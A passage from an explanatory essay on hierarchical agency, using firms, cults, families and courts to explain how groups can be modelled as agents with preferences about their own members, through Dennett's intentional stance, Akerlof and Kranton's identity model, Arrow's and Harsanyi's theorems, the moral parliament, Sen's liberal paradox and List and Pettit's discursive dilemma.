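# Hierarchical agency: modelling groups as agents that have preferences about their own members

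## Groups as agents: the terms and the problem

Hierarchical agency is the study of agents that contain other agents. People talk about firms, states, churches and families as if each had aims and opinions, and they talk about the individuals inside them in the same way. They usually describe only one level at a time. For example, an economist who studies competition between two carmakers treats each carmaker as a single decision-maker and ignores its staff. Hierarchical agency concerns cases where both levels matter at once, especially when a group has aims for its own members.

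A standard example is a firm that wants its employees to be more loyal. Jan Kulveit, who leads a research group in Prague on complex systems and AI, gave Filan this example in *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, along with a cult that wants its members to be more cultish and a country that wants its citizens to be more patriotic. Such sentences are easy to understand but much harder to express in a formal model. The firm consists, at least in part, of its employees, so if their wants help determine what the firm wants, the firm seems to want to change part of what determines its own wants. "Loyal" is also ambiguous. It could mean that employees stay and work hard for whatever reason, that they believe the firm's success will be good for them, or that they want the firm to succeed for its own sake. Higher pay might get employees to work hard without changing what they want.

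### Agents, members and layers

Here, an agent is a system whose behaviour one can usefully predict by ascribing beliefs and goals to it. According to List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, such a system must have states that represent how things are (its beliefs), states that encode how it would like things to be (its goals), and a capacity to act on its surroundings to pursue those goals, guided by those beliefs. Even a thermostat meets these conditions, with its temperature reading as a belief, its target temperature as a goal, and its heating switch as a means of acting.

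Formal models usually represent an agent's beliefs as probabilities and its goals as a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how much the agent prefers it. Suppose a firm thinks there is a 60% chance that demand will rise, and a new factory would earn it 10 million if demand rises and lose it 5 million if not. The expected gain is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5 = 4 million, so a firm that cares only about expected profit builds the factory. Economists' theory of the firm works this way, as List points out, and a long tradition in international relations treats states similarly. Game-theoretic models of the Cold War had two players, the United States and the Soviet Union.

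A composite agent is an agent made up of other agents, called its members. Much of the literature uses the terms "superagent" and "subagent" instead. A layer is one level of description, such as the employees, the departments or the whole firm. Membership is relative, so a sales department is a composite agent with respect to its staff and a member with respect to the firm.

Some theorists apply the idea below the level of the individual. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) treats a person's drives to eat, sleep and play as possible members of the person. On this view, someone may agree with a group overall while their drive to eat conflicts with the group's aim of productivity. Whether a mind really divides into agents is contentious. The answer may differ from the one for firms, because employees are clearly agents, while calling a drive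 to eat an agent needs justification.

### Three ways to predict a system

The definition of an agent in terms of prediction comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), he asked how someone playing chess against a computer might predict its next move.

One could take the physical stance by finding out the machine's exact physical state and applying the laws of nature. This would work in principle, but nobody could do the calculation. One could instead take the design stance, ignoring the physics and assuming that the machine will do what it is programmed to do. People predict alarm clocks this way without knowing whether a spring or a battery drives them. But by 1971 the best chess programs were already too complex for even their own designers to predict this way. The remaining option is the intentional stance. The player assumes that the computer has certain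 information about the board and wants to win, works out the most rational move given that information and goal, and expects the computer to make it.

One objection to the intentional stance is that it works on anything. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, gives the example of the lectern in the lecture room. If we suppose that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, we can correctly predict that it will stay put. Dennett answered that this prediction adds nothing, because everyone already knew that the lectern would not move and chose the beliefs and desires to fit. With people, animals and chess computers, however, the intentional stance yields predictions that nobody could practically get in another way.

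Kulveit restates this test in terms of description length, defining an agent as a system that has a short and efficient description in the intentional stance. For example, "The cat is chasing the mouse" compresses an enormous amount of physical detail.

Firms do well on this test. If a supermarket learns that a rival will open across the road, someone who has never met its managers can predict that it will cut prices or advertise more, by assuming that it wants to keep its customers and knows about the rival. The prediction still holds if the pricing manager resigns next week. Dennett made the same kind of point about a stockbroker who orders 500 shares of General Motors. The broker could place the order in indefinitely many ways, using different finger movements and different words, and the market would respond to all of them in much the same way. An observer who tracked only the movements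 would miss a real pattern. Likewise, many different people and meetings could produce the same price cut.

We can predict that a crowd in a shopping mall will spread out among the shops and be home by evening because we know that individual shoppers have errands and homes. As with the lectern, saying that the crowd wants these things adds nothing to the prediction. The crowd also doesn't use information as a firm does. If one shopper learns that the north exit is locked, no procedure passes this on to the others, and a fire alarm may send hundreds of people to the locked door. Each of them acts sensibly on what he or she knows, and it would be odd to explain the resulting crush by a belief of the crowd.

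In *Hierarchical Agency*, a published dialogue between Kulveit and the language model Claude, Claude contrasted a firm with a mall crowd. Kulveit accepted the contrast but admitted having no satisfactory answer yet to what separates a real composite agent from "a bunch of agents hanging out together".

Some philosophers would say that even the firm is an agent only figuratively. Anthony Quinton, whom List quotes, held that ascribing an attitude to a group is an indirect way of ascribing it to the members. For example, to say that the industrial working class is determined to resist a law is to say that all or most industrial workers are. List grants that Quinton may be right about the working class, which has no organisation as such, but denies that the same is true of firms and states. In 1971 Dennett treated the choice of stance as purely pragmatic, and a chess player could switch stances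 at will. By 1981 he was stressing that, although anyone is free to adopt the intentional stance or not, its success or failure with a given system is an objective fact. On the later view, the supermarket's agency does not depend on the observer. There are stricter, formal tests of group agency, but the basic vocabulary does not require them.

### Two ways to care about what members want

The claim that a composite agent's preferences "include" its members' preferences can be read in two very different ways.

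On one reading, the group counts how far its members get what they want. A caring family is like this. If a daughter wants to study music, the family ranks futures in which she does so above futures in which she doesn't, because that is what she wants. A simple model gives each outcome *x* a score for the family by adding up the members' own utilities for it, with a weight for each member:

U_family(*x*) = w₁u₁(*x*) + w₂u₂(*x*) + …

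The family's ranking of outcomes takes the members' utility functions as given. If the daughter loses interest in music and takes up medicine, u₁ changes, the ranking changes with it, and the family starts looking at medical schools.

On the other reading, the group wants its members to want certain things, as a cult does. Suppose a recruit begins to want to study medicine in another city. The cult objects to the desire itself, even before she acts on it, and tries to remove it rather than revise its own plans to suit her. A model can represent this kind of preference only if its description of outcomes includes what the recruit wants, as well as where she lives and how she spends her days.

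Such a desire is a preference about members, meaning a composite agent's preference over what its members want, believe or do. It can be instrumental. Kulveit describes the firm's wish for loyalty this way, because loyal employees help it get other things. It can also be benign. Parents who pay for music lessons because their daughter loves music may also hope that she will grow up to care about honesty. They give weight to what she wants and try to shape some of it, and most firms, schools and states do both with their members. The mixture is hard to judge from outside because members whom a group has successfully shaped tend to approve of the result. For this reason, cults have become a test case for theories in this area.

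### Upward and downward

Influence between layers runs in two directions. In the upward relation, members shape the group by voting, arguing, joining, leaving and doing its work. In the downward relation, the group shapes its members through pay and rules as well as training, uniforms and ritual. Scholars have good mathematics for each direction by itself.

Social choice theory covers the upward relation. It studies rules for combining individual preferences into a collective one. Its standard models take the individuals' preferences as inputs. The collective result can be fair or unfair to the members, but the models cannot represent a group that wants its members to have different preferences.

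For the downward relation there is a model built around something very close to the loyal employee. Akerlof and Kranton (2005), in *Identity and the Economics of Organizations*, begin with the US military academy at West Point, where new cadets lose their hair and their clothes on the first day and repeat a prescribed salute until they get it exactly right. The Army wants cadets to end up with the Army's own goals. Standard economic models cannot express this, since in them a person's preferences are fixed and depend only on money and effort. Akerlof and Kranton therefore let a worker be either an insider, who identifies with the firm, or an outsider, who does not. The worker's utility is

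U = ln *y* − *e* + I_c − t_c |*e**(c) − *e*|

where *y* is income, *e* is effort and *c* is the worker's category, insider or outsider. I_c is the satisfaction of belonging to that category. The last term is the discomfort of falling short of its ideal: *e**(c) is the effort that the ideal insider or outsider would make, and t_c sets how much a departure from it hurts. The ideal insider works hard. The ideal outsider does as little as possible.

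The firm cannot see effort, only whether revenue is high or low. Hard work makes high revenue more likely, so the firm pays more when revenue is high. Suppose hard work lowers a worker's utility by one unit compared with slacking. An insider who slacks saves that unit but loses t_c in discomfort, so the prospect of better pay has to make up only 1 − t_c. An outsider who works hard loses both that unit and t_c, so pay has to make up 1 + t_c. If t_c is 0.4 for both, the firm must offer the insider an expected gain worth 0.6 units and the outsider one worth 1.4. The outsider's pay must then differ more between good and bad months, which costs the firm money because workers want compensation for uncertain pay. The firm may therefore do well to spend something on turning outsiders into insiders. Akerlof and Kranton expect this most where effort is hard to observe and matters most, as in battle,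 and they find that armies do rely more on identity than civilian firms do. Their comparison is a plausibility check on familiar cases rather than a strict test.

This model gives one exact meaning to "the firm wants its employees to be more loyal": the firm expects higher profits if their utility functions change. But it treats the firm as a separate party whose profit function doesn't depend on what the workers want. In real firms, employees who have been trained to be loyal can be promoted and later set the firm's goals. Neither social choice theory nor this model represents influence in both directions, from the firm to its employees' preferences and from those preferences back to the firm's goals.

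In its founding announcement (2022), Kulveit's Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group called for a "vertical game theory" to fill the gap. The group calls ordinary game theory horizontal because it relates agents on the same layer, such as two people or two countries. It grants that models of markets already include influence in both directions between the market and its traders, but finds the range of interactions in them too narrow. A vertical theory should also cover conflicts such as a team and its parent company competing for the loyalty of the same employees. The group's interest comes from AI safety, because it expects AI systems to operate among firms and states that are often more powerful than any individual. According to Kulveit, relations between layers are still described only in words, as cooperation and threats were long before game theory gave them a mathematical form.

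"Upward" and "downward" don't indicate who is stronger. Kulveit's example of a weak composite agent is a university's Tea Appreciation Society. It can plan a tasting, and it may well want its members to take oolong more seriously. But they can leave at any time with little effect on their lives, while the society can't exist without them. In a cult, at the other extreme, the group is much stronger than its members. Kulveit also describes the opposite failure, in which so much agency moves down to the members that the group becomes very weak or falls apart.

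There are four main views of what a composite agent is. In the first, it is an aggregate whose preferences are derived from its members' preferences by a vote or a weighted sum. In the second, it has its own judgments, which can differ from its members' judgments. In the third, it is a coalition whose members have different interests and bargain over how the group will make decisions. In the fourth, it is an agent with goals about its members, including goals about what they should want.

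## The group as the sum of its members' votes or utilities

The simplest account of what a group wants derives it entirely from what its members want. Suppose three people own a bakery. Two vote to open on Sundays and one votes against, so the bakery opens. On this account, "the bakery wants to open on Sundays" describes three votes and an aggregation rule, which takes members' preferences or judgments as inputs and returns a collective result.

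Someone who doubts that groups literally want things can accept this view, because it assumes only people, their preferences and a procedure for combining them. It also makes the group's good depend on its members. The economist John Harsanyi based his version on the principle that collective evaluations depend only on individual ones, not on what he called "the separate interests of a superindividual state", a phrase that Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) quote in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*. If a politician claims that some sacrifice is good for the nation, a defender of this view can ask which people in the nation would benefit.

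Some theorems also strongly support this view. In 1952 Kenneth May proved that majority rule is the only rule for choosing between two options that meets four modest conditions. It accepts any combination of votes, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and responds to changes of mind, so that a voter who switches to an option never hurts it and can break a tie in its favour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* adds that majority rule gives each voter the highest expected utility if every voter gains one unit from getting his or her way and is as likely to favour one option as the other.

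That result assumes equal stakes. Suppose two partners would each gain 1 unit from Sunday opening, but the third would lose 5 because she looks after her father on Sundays. Under majority rule the shop opens, for a net loss of 3 units. If each vote is weighted by the voter's stake, she has 5 votes against 2, and the shop stays closed. With two options, stake-weighted voting always maximises total utility, so counting votes is the special case of adding up utilities in which all stakes are equal.

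### A majority without a preference

Problems arise once there are three options. The partners could spend a year's profit on opening a second shop, buying a new oven or paying off a loan.

| Partner | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | shop | oven | loan |
| Ben | oven | loan | shop |
| Chloe | loan | shop | oven |

Ana and Chloe prefer the shop to the oven. Ana and Ben prefer the oven to the loan. Ben and Chloe prefer the loan to the shop, so the group's majority preferences form a cycle. The Marquis de Condorcet discovered cycles of this kind in 1785.

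Each partner has a sensible ranking of the options, but the majority's preferences don't form a ranking. Whatever the bakery does, two of its three owners would have preferred the same alternative. No utility function can represent these majority preferences, because it would have to assign the shop a higher number than the oven, the oven a higher number than the loan, and the loan a higher number than the shop.

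If the partners vote on two options first and then put the winner against the third, the order of voting decides the outcome. Starting with shop against oven leads to the loan, starting with oven against loan leads to the shop, and starting with loan against shop leads to the oven. Knowing who set the agenda would help someone predict the bakery's decision much more than knowing what the majority wants, so this majority is not an agent on the predictive definition.

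Three people can strictly rank three options in 216 ways, and only 12 of these produce a cycle. If all rankings were equally likely, cycles would become more common with more voters and more options, and would be probable with many of both. But real rankings are not equally likely, and even small systematic departures from that assumption can make cycles much rarer.

### Arrow's theorem

Perhaps some rule other than majority voting would do better. Kenneth Arrow, then a graduate student in economics, approached this by writing down properties that a good rule should have and asking which rules have them. In plain words, his conditions are:

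- **Unrestricted domain:** the rule works whatever rankings the members happen to have.
- **Social ordering:** the result is always a ranking from better to worse, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- **Weak Pareto:** if every member strictly prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- **Non-dictatorship:** there is no member whose strict preferences always become the group's, whatever the others want.
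- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** as far as members' preferences matter, the group's ranking of two options depends only on how the members rank those two.

Arrow proved in 1951 that with more than two options, no rule meets all five. Majority voting meets every condition except social ordering.

Other familiar rules fail in other ways. The Borda count, which gives 2 points for a first place, 1 for a second and 0 for a third, always produces a ranking but violates independence. Suppose the bakery now has five partners. Three rank shop, oven, loan, and two rank oven, shop, loan. The shop wins with 8 points to the oven's 7. If the two oven supporters move the shop to the bottom of their lists, the shop drops to 6 points and the oven wins with 7. The group's ranking of the shop and the oven has reversed, although no partner has changed their own ranking of the two.

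The two oven supporters could do this dishonestly. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that the problem is general. If a rule accepts all rankings, always picks a single winner, leaves at least three options able to win and has no dictator, then in some situation a member will do better by misreporting their ranking. Such a rule is not incentive-compatible, meaning that participants do not always do best by following it honestly. A group that builds its preferences from those of its members therefore has to work with what they choose to report.

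Arrow's theorem shows that no rule meeting his other conditions can guarantee a coherent group preference for every possible set of members. The political scientist William Riker took this to show that government by the will of the people is an incoherent idea, which goes too far, because the preferences of a particular group's members may still combine into a coherent group preference. Suppose the partners have settled on the second shop and disagree only about how much to spend. Ana favours 10,000, Ben 20,000 and Chloe 40,000, and each prefers figures closer to their own favourite. Ben's figure then beats any lower figure, because Chloe votes with him, and any higher figure, because Ana does.

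Preferences like these, with one peak each along a shared line, are called single-peaked. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) explains, Duncan Black showed in 1948 that single-peaked preferences never produce a majority cycle when the number of voters is odd, and that the middle voter's favourite wins. Discussion may help make preferences single-peaked, and experiments with citizens who deliberate before voting are consistent with this. The bakery's majority has coherent preferences about the budget for a shop, but not about whether to have one, because a majority's coherence depends on how its members' rankings happen to fit together.

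### Adding up utilities

Arrow's rules use only rankings, so they cannot distinguish a member's mild preference from a strong one. Arrow thought this information would be useless anyway, because he saw no sense in adding one person's utility to another's. In 1955 Harsanyi gave a reason to add them. His theorem concerns choices under uncertainty, where gambles can measure how strongly each person prefers one thing to another.

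Suppose parents are buying a present for each of their two children, Mia and Leo. Both children want a bicycle most and socks least, so we set each child's utility at 1 for a bicycle and 0 for socks. Mia is indifferent between a paint set and a gamble with an 80% chance of a bicycle and a 20% chance of socks, so her utility for the paint set is 0.8. Leo is indifferent between a football and an even chance of a bicycle or socks, so his utility for the football is 0.5.

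The theorem, as Coulhon and Mongin (1989) state it, assumes that the members and the group all maximise expected utility, and that the group is indifferent between two prospects whenever all its members are. It follows that the group's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities, as in the caring family, plus a constant.

Harsanyi's first proof was faulty, as Coulhon and Mongin point out, but later writers supplied sound ones, such as the geometric argument in *More on Harsanyi's utilitarian cardinal welfare theorem* (1985). Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give a proof that needs almost no mathematics, and it carries over to the presents. Let the parents' utility be 1 if both children get bicycles and 0 if both get socks. The parents toss a coin and consider two plans:

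- **Together:** on heads, Mia gets the paint set and Leo the football. On tails, both get socks.
- **Apart:** on heads, Mia gets the paint set and Leo gets socks. On tails, Mia gets socks and Leo the football.

Under either plan, Mia has a 50% chance of the paint set and Leo a 50% chance of the football. Neither child minds which plan the parents choose, so the parents must be indifferent too. The expected utility of Together is half of U(paint, football), since socks for both count as 0. The expected utility of Apart is half of U(paint, socks) plus half of U(socks, football). Setting them equal and doubling gives

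U(paint, football) = U(paint, socks) + U(socks, football)

The parents' utility for the pair of presents is therefore the sum of a part for Mia and a part for Leo. To find Mia's part, suppose Leo gets nothing, and replace Mia's paint set with an 80% chance of a bicycle. Both children are indifferent to the change, so the parents must be too, which means U(paint, nothing) = 0.8 × U(bicycle, nothing). If the parents give the children equal weight, U(bicycle, nothing) is 0.5, and Mia's part is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Leo's part, for the socks, is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The parents' utility for the paint set and socks is 0.4 + 0.25 = 0.65.

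Suppose the parents object that they strictly prefer Together because it treats the children alike. They should then still prefer it if the chance of heads under Together fell slightly, say to 49%. But both children would now prefer Apart, which still offers 50%, so the parents would be choosing a plan that gives each child a worse prospect. Probably the best argument for the weighted sum is that a group which handles risk coherently but departs from the sum may choose an option that every member likes less.

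Some philosophers accept this consequence and hold that a group should respect unanimous preferences over final outcomes but not over gambles. They can point out that Apart is certain to leave one child with socks and the other with something better. Others reject the axioms of expected utility. A further objection, which belongs with theories of bargaining, is that weighted sums divide a cake badly.

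The unanimity premise is crucial for groups as agents. Kaarel Hänni's interest in the theorem came partly from hierarchical agency, and the proof in *Harsányi's Utilitarian Theorem* (Hänni, 2023) makes the premise's role clear. It represents each agent's utilities as a vector with one number per outcome. If the group's vector is not a linear combination of the members' vectors and a constant vector, it has a component perpendicular to all of them. Shifting the outcome probabilities slightly in that direction changes the group's expected utility but no member's. The group would then care about something that none of its members cares about, which the premise forbids.

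A firm might want to keep its founder's name even if none of its owners or employees cares either way. Such a firm violates the theorem's premise, but it need not be incoherent. Hänni lists the European Union, a country and a family among the groups to which the theorem might apply, but warns that some collectives may have preferences they don't hold on behalf of their members. The theorem describes coherent groups with no concerns of their own, but it can't show that real groups have none.

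It also doesn't settle how much each member counts. The weights can even be negative if the premise is only that the group is indifferent whenever all its members are. A group whose utility is minus the sum of its members' utilities satisfies that premise, yet it prefers whatever lowers their total. Negative weights are excluded by a stronger premise, that the group finds a prospect at least as good as another whenever every member does. But this still allows a weight of 0.99 for one child and 0.01 for the other. Giving both children a utility of 1 for a bicycle was also only a convention, because their preferences between gambles don't show whether a bicycle would make Leo happier than it would make Mia.

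Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) recount that Amartya Sen criticised Harsanyi's theorems as hardly relevant to social ethics. The standard objection is that the utilities in the theorems may not measure well-being, in which case adding them up does not support utilitarianism. This matters less if the aim is only to describe what a group prefers, because the sum then only has to fit the group's choices. But the weight each member has in the sum is then a fact to discover, and it may reflect the member's power in the group more than how much consideration they deserve.

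Harsanyi also assumes that everyone assigns the same probabilities to outcomes. Suppose instead that two men are considering a duel, and each believes he has an 80% chance of winning. Winning is worth 1 to each man and losing is worth −2. Each expects 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, so both want to fight. But one of them must lose, so their total will be −1 whoever wins. Their preference is unanimous only because their beliefs contradict each other, and a group that respected it would be making a mistake. Members of real groups often disagree about the facts, which considerably limits where the theorem applies.

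### A parliament of interests

A weighted sum needs an exchange rate between one member's utility and another's. In *Moral uncertainty towards a solution* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom, working with Toby Ord, proposed a model that doesn't need one. The model is for a person who is unsure which moral theory is true. The person imagines a parliament to which each theory sends delegates in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain and vote, and the person does what the parliament decides. The delegates could equally represent regions of a country or departments of a firm.

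Bostrom gives the example of a person who assigns 90% probability to egoism and 10% to utilitarianism. The utilitarian delegates are outnumbered and would lose every vote, but they can trade away their influence on matters they care little about to get their way on one they care about a great deal. The person might end up giving away part of their income and otherwise living selfishly.

Under ordinary majority rule, though, the egoists have no reason to trade, because they win anyway. Bostrom therefore has the delegates believe that each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) develops this into a procedure called proportional chances voting, which can be carried out by drawing a single ballot at random.

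Suppose a river council has 60 delegates for farmers, who want to irrigate all year, and 40 for anglers, who want no irrigation. Each side's utility is 1 for its own plan and 0 for the other side's. A third plan, to irrigate only outside the spawning season, is worth 0.8 to both. Under majority rule, the farmers vote for their own plan and get 1. If each plan's chance of being chosen instead equals its share of the votes, and each side votes for its own plan, the farmers expect 0.6 and the anglers 0.4. If everyone votes for the seasonal plan, both sides get 0.8.

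The farmers now have a reason to negotiate with people they could otherwise have ignored. Each delegate controls one percentage point of the probability, so even a very small minority is worth winning over. Group size still matters, because the farmers would refuse any plan worth less than 0.6 to them, while the anglers would accept any plan worth more than 0.4 to them.

The lottery makes compromise attractive, but something else has to enforce it. If the anglers keep their word and the farmers secretly vote for year-round irrigation, the farmers' expected utility is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.92. The anglers face a similar temptation, and if both sides break the deal, the farmers' expected utility returns to 0.6 and the anglers' to 0.4. Theorists call the lottery without bargaining "random dictator". Newberry and Ord find that name misleading for their version, because after bargaining the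 drawn ballot may well be for a compromise.

Newberry and Ord's main example is Kira, who is choosing dinner. She gives 40% credence to the view that only human welfare counts, 30% to a view that also counts pigs but not clams, 10% to a view that counts all animals, and 20% to a ban on pork. The pork pie is best under her most probable theory. Linguine with clams is the dish most likely to be permissible, at 50%. Newberry and Ord expect the parliament to choose lentil curry, which few delegates rank first but none strongly opposes. The delegates who object to pork would bargain hard to draw votes away from the pie, and those who also object to killing clams would do the same with the linguine. They acknowledge that this is an informed guess, since the example doesn't specify enough to derive a result.

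In both versions of the model, the delegates bargain as if a lottery will decide, but the option with the most votes then wins, which avoids unlucky draws. This works for imaginary delegates because we can stipulate that they don't know the actual rule. Real members would soon notice, so a real group that wanted the same incentive to bargain would have to hold the lottery and sometimes accept a result that hardly anyone voted for.

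Newberry and Ord also argue that weighted sums are bad at finding compromises. Suppose option A is worth 1 to one side and 0.05 to the other, B is the reverse, and C is worth 0.5 to both. No choice of weights makes C the best option. With equal weights, A and B each score 0.525 and C scores 0.5, and unequal weights raise the score of either A or B. Yet many people would choose C, since A and B are each barely tolerable to one side. This objection is less damaging than it looks, because tossing a coin between A and B gives each side an expected 0.525, so delegates who maximise expected utility would prefer the toss to C.

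A clearer advantage of the parliament is that no delegation gets more votes by declaring that more is at stake. In a weighted sum, a member with enormous utilities can outweigh all the others, which gives everyone a reason to exaggerate. But Condorcet's cycle returns in the parliament if three equal delegations rank the options as Ana, Ben and Chloe do and vote on each pair separately. Newberry and Ord consider this a major theoretical defect. The cycle disappears if the delegates settle every decision in one grand bargain, but nobody could work out what that bargain would be.

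Simpler forms of proportional influence are already in use. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant note in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* that philanthropists distribute billions of dollars by something like splitting their money among causes in proportion to their confidence in the theories that recommend each one.

### Preferences about other people's conduct

People have preferences about how others live, as well as about shared decisions and their own lives. Sen (1970) wrote in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* that if you want pink walls, society should let you have them even if most people would like to see your walls white. He turned this idea into a very weak condition, that at least two people each have the final say over at least one pair of options, and proved that it conflicts with respecting unanimous preferences.

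The example has two characters, Lewd and Prude, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Lewd's first choice is for Prude to read it, his second is to read it himself, and his last is for nobody to read it. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but he would rather read it himself than have Lewd read it.

Lewd has the final say over whether he reads the book or nobody does, so the group ranks "Lewd reads it" above "nobody reads it". Prude has the same right over his own reading, so the group ranks "nobody reads it" above "Prude reads it". But both men prefer "Prude reads it" to "Lewd reads it", so the group does too. Unanimity and a small amount of personal freedom are therefore enough to make the group's preferences form a cycle, even without a majority vote.

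The cycle arises because each man cares so much about what the other reads. Some theorists therefore keep both principles and exclude such "meddlesome" preferences from the inputs. Others object to how Sen formalises rights. Claude Hillinger and Victoria Lapham argued that liberalism has no general presumption in favour of free choice where one person's choices affect others. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal: Reply* (1971), Sen called that kind of liberalism an "empty box", because it would protect an action only as long as nobody objected to it. Sen seems right, since a right to paint your walls pink matters only when somebody minds.

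Harsanyi's sum avoids the cycle but doesn't protect Prude's right to decide whether he reads the book. Suppose Lewd's utilities are 1 if Prude reads the book, 0.6 if Lewd reads it and 0 if nobody does, while Prude's utilities for the same outcomes are 0.5, 0 and 1. With equal weights, "Prude reads it" wins with 1.5, against 1 for leaving the book unread. Prude has to read a book he would rather leave alone, largely because Lewd would enjoy the thought of it. Hänni suspects that the unanimity premise is acceptable only when members' preferences concern their own welfare.

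Sen's paradox is about as close as standard social choice theory comes to modelling the firm that wants loyal employees. Lewd and Prude have preferences about each other's conduct, which the options can represent because each option specifies who reads what. But these are the two men's own preferences, and the group has none about its members. If Lewd wanted Prude to *like* such books, the options would also have to describe Prude's tastes, which raises further difficulties.

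All these models take the members' preferences as fixed inputs, so they represent the members' influence on the group but not the group's influence on its members. As a result, Arrow's definition of a dictator can include someone who only follows others. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of Zelig, a man with no opinions of his own, who adopts those of whoever sits closest to him. On a committee of three that votes by majority, Zelig and his neighbour always agree, so whatever Zelig strictly prefers wins. This makes him a dictator by Arrow's definition, which compares members' preferences with the group's but leaves out where the members got them. Similarly, if a cult has brought all its recruits round to its leader's aims, majority rule, Harsanyi's sum and the parliament would each return those aims as what the members unanimously want.

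## The group as an agent with judgments of its own

A court that orders someone to pay damages has to give reasons that support the order. A promotions committee has to judge whether a candidate is qualified, has enough experience and will get on with her colleagues, as well as whether to promote her. Groups like these have to answer several connected questions consistently. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that such a group must sometimes hold a view that most of its members reject. In *Group agency* (2011), they conclude that companies, churches and states can be agents in their own right, although they consist only of people.

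Their standard for agency is modest. One of their examples is a simple robot that finds bottles lying on a table and sets them upright, adjusting its movements to each bottle's size and position. Like the robot, a group needs to represent how things are, and the difficulty for a group is forming representations that don't contradict one another.

### Three judges

The best-known example comes from the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager. Three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. The defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant's conduct would breach a contract of that kind.

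| | Valid contract? | Conduct a breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 2 | no | yes | no |
| Judge 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Although each judge is consistent, the majority is inconsistent because it accepts both conditions for liability and denies liability. Pettit calls the general problem the discursive dilemma because it can arise in any group that reasons from some judgments to others.

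The questions can come up months apart. Suppose a political party votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it has to decide whether to cut other spending. A majority could easily favour each of the first two policies and oppose the third, and different people may make up the majority each time. If the party wants its programme to be consistent, it must overrule one of its majorities.

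### The impossibility theorem

Majority voting is not the only rule with this problem. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved a theorem about any rule that turns members' yes-or-no judgments into collective ones. The group has at least two members, and the questions include at least two independent propositions, their conjunction ("both are true") and the denial of that conjunction. The theorem has three conditions on the rule:

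- Universal domain: the rule accepts any combination of members' judgments, as long as each member's own judgments are rational.
- Anonymity: it makes no difference which member holds which set of judgments.
- Systematicity: the collective judgment on a proposition depends only on who accepts that proposition, and it depends on this in the same way for every proposition.

No rule that meets all three conditions can guarantee that the group accepts each proposition or its denial (completeness), never accepts both (consistency), and accepts whatever follows from what it already accepts (deductive closure).

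The judges' table contains most of the proof. Under anonymity and systematicity, two propositions with equally many supporters must get the same answer. "There was a valid contract", "the conduct was a breach" and "the defendant is not liable" each have two supporters, so the court must accept all three or none. If it accepts all three, the first two imply that the defendant is liable, which contradicts the third. If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept that the defendant is liable, which implies a valid contract, and the court has not accepted that there was one. List and Pettit extend the table to larger odd-numbered groups by adding members in pairs who cancel each other out. In an even-numbered group, a tie over liability is enough, because the court would have to accept both liability and its denial, or neither.

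The theorem resembles Arrow's, but it concerns judgments on connected propositions rather than rankings of options. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2004) compares the two. As with Arrow's theorem, a group can avoid the impossibility by giving up one of the conditions.

The group might give up universal domain and hope that its members' views follow a pattern that keeps the majority consistent. Suppose an odd number of members can be ordered so that, on every question, those who say yes are all on one side of those who say no. The majority then agrees with the middle member on everything, so it is as consistent as that member is. Our three judges can't be ordered this way. The group might instead give up completeness and accept only what a large enough majority supports. With *k* questions, requiring support from more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of the members prevents contradictions.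 For the court's three questions that means more than two thirds, so all three judges would have to agree. They aren't unanimous on any question, so the court would not reach a verdict. The group could also give up anonymity and let one person decide everything.

The remaining condition is systematicity, which List and Pettit concede is the most controversial of the three. Groups give it up whenever they vote on some questions and derive their answers to the rest.

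### Voting on premises or on the conclusion

Under a premise-based procedure, the judges vote on the contract and on the breach, and the court derives its verdict from the results. Both premises pass by two votes to one, so the defendant is liable. Under a conclusion-based procedure, the judges vote only on liability, and the defendant is found not liable by two votes to one.

The conclusion-based court has a verdict but no reasons for it. To justify the verdict, the court must deny the contract, the breach, or both, and the votes on liability don't determine which. Choosing the consistent set of answers that departs least from the judges' own doesn't settle the matter, because three sets tie. Accepting both grounds and finding the defendant liable, accepting only the contract, and accepting only the breach each depart from the judges' answers in four places.

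Premise-based voting can also reject an outcome that most members favour. In an example from *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (2003), an appellant gets a retrial if the first trial used inadmissible evidence or a forced confession. One judge finds only the first fault, another finds only the second, and the third finds neither. Two judges favour a retrial, but each ground fails by two votes to one, so a premise-based court refuses it.

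A group can even make a decision that all its members reject. List and Pettit imagine three workers who own a company and are deciding whether to forgo a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree that they should do it only if the danger is serious, the guard would work and the loss of pay is bearable. The first worker doubts that the guard would work, the second doubts that the danger is serious, and the third can't bear the loss. Each premise has majority support, so a premise-based company will make the sacrifice even though all three workers reject it.

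This is a problem for Quinton's view that talk of a group's attitudes is really about its members. "The company thinks the sacrifice worthwhile" can't mean that most of its workers think so, since none of them does. The procedure also violates the unanimity principles behind Arrow's and Harsanyi's theorems. This objection may be weaker than it looks, because the workers, like the two duellists who both expect to win, reach the same conclusion from conflicting beliefs. On each question, the majority thinks the dissenter is wrong. If the majority is usually right about such questions, the company may do better to follow the premises.

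### How a group can be real and consist only of people

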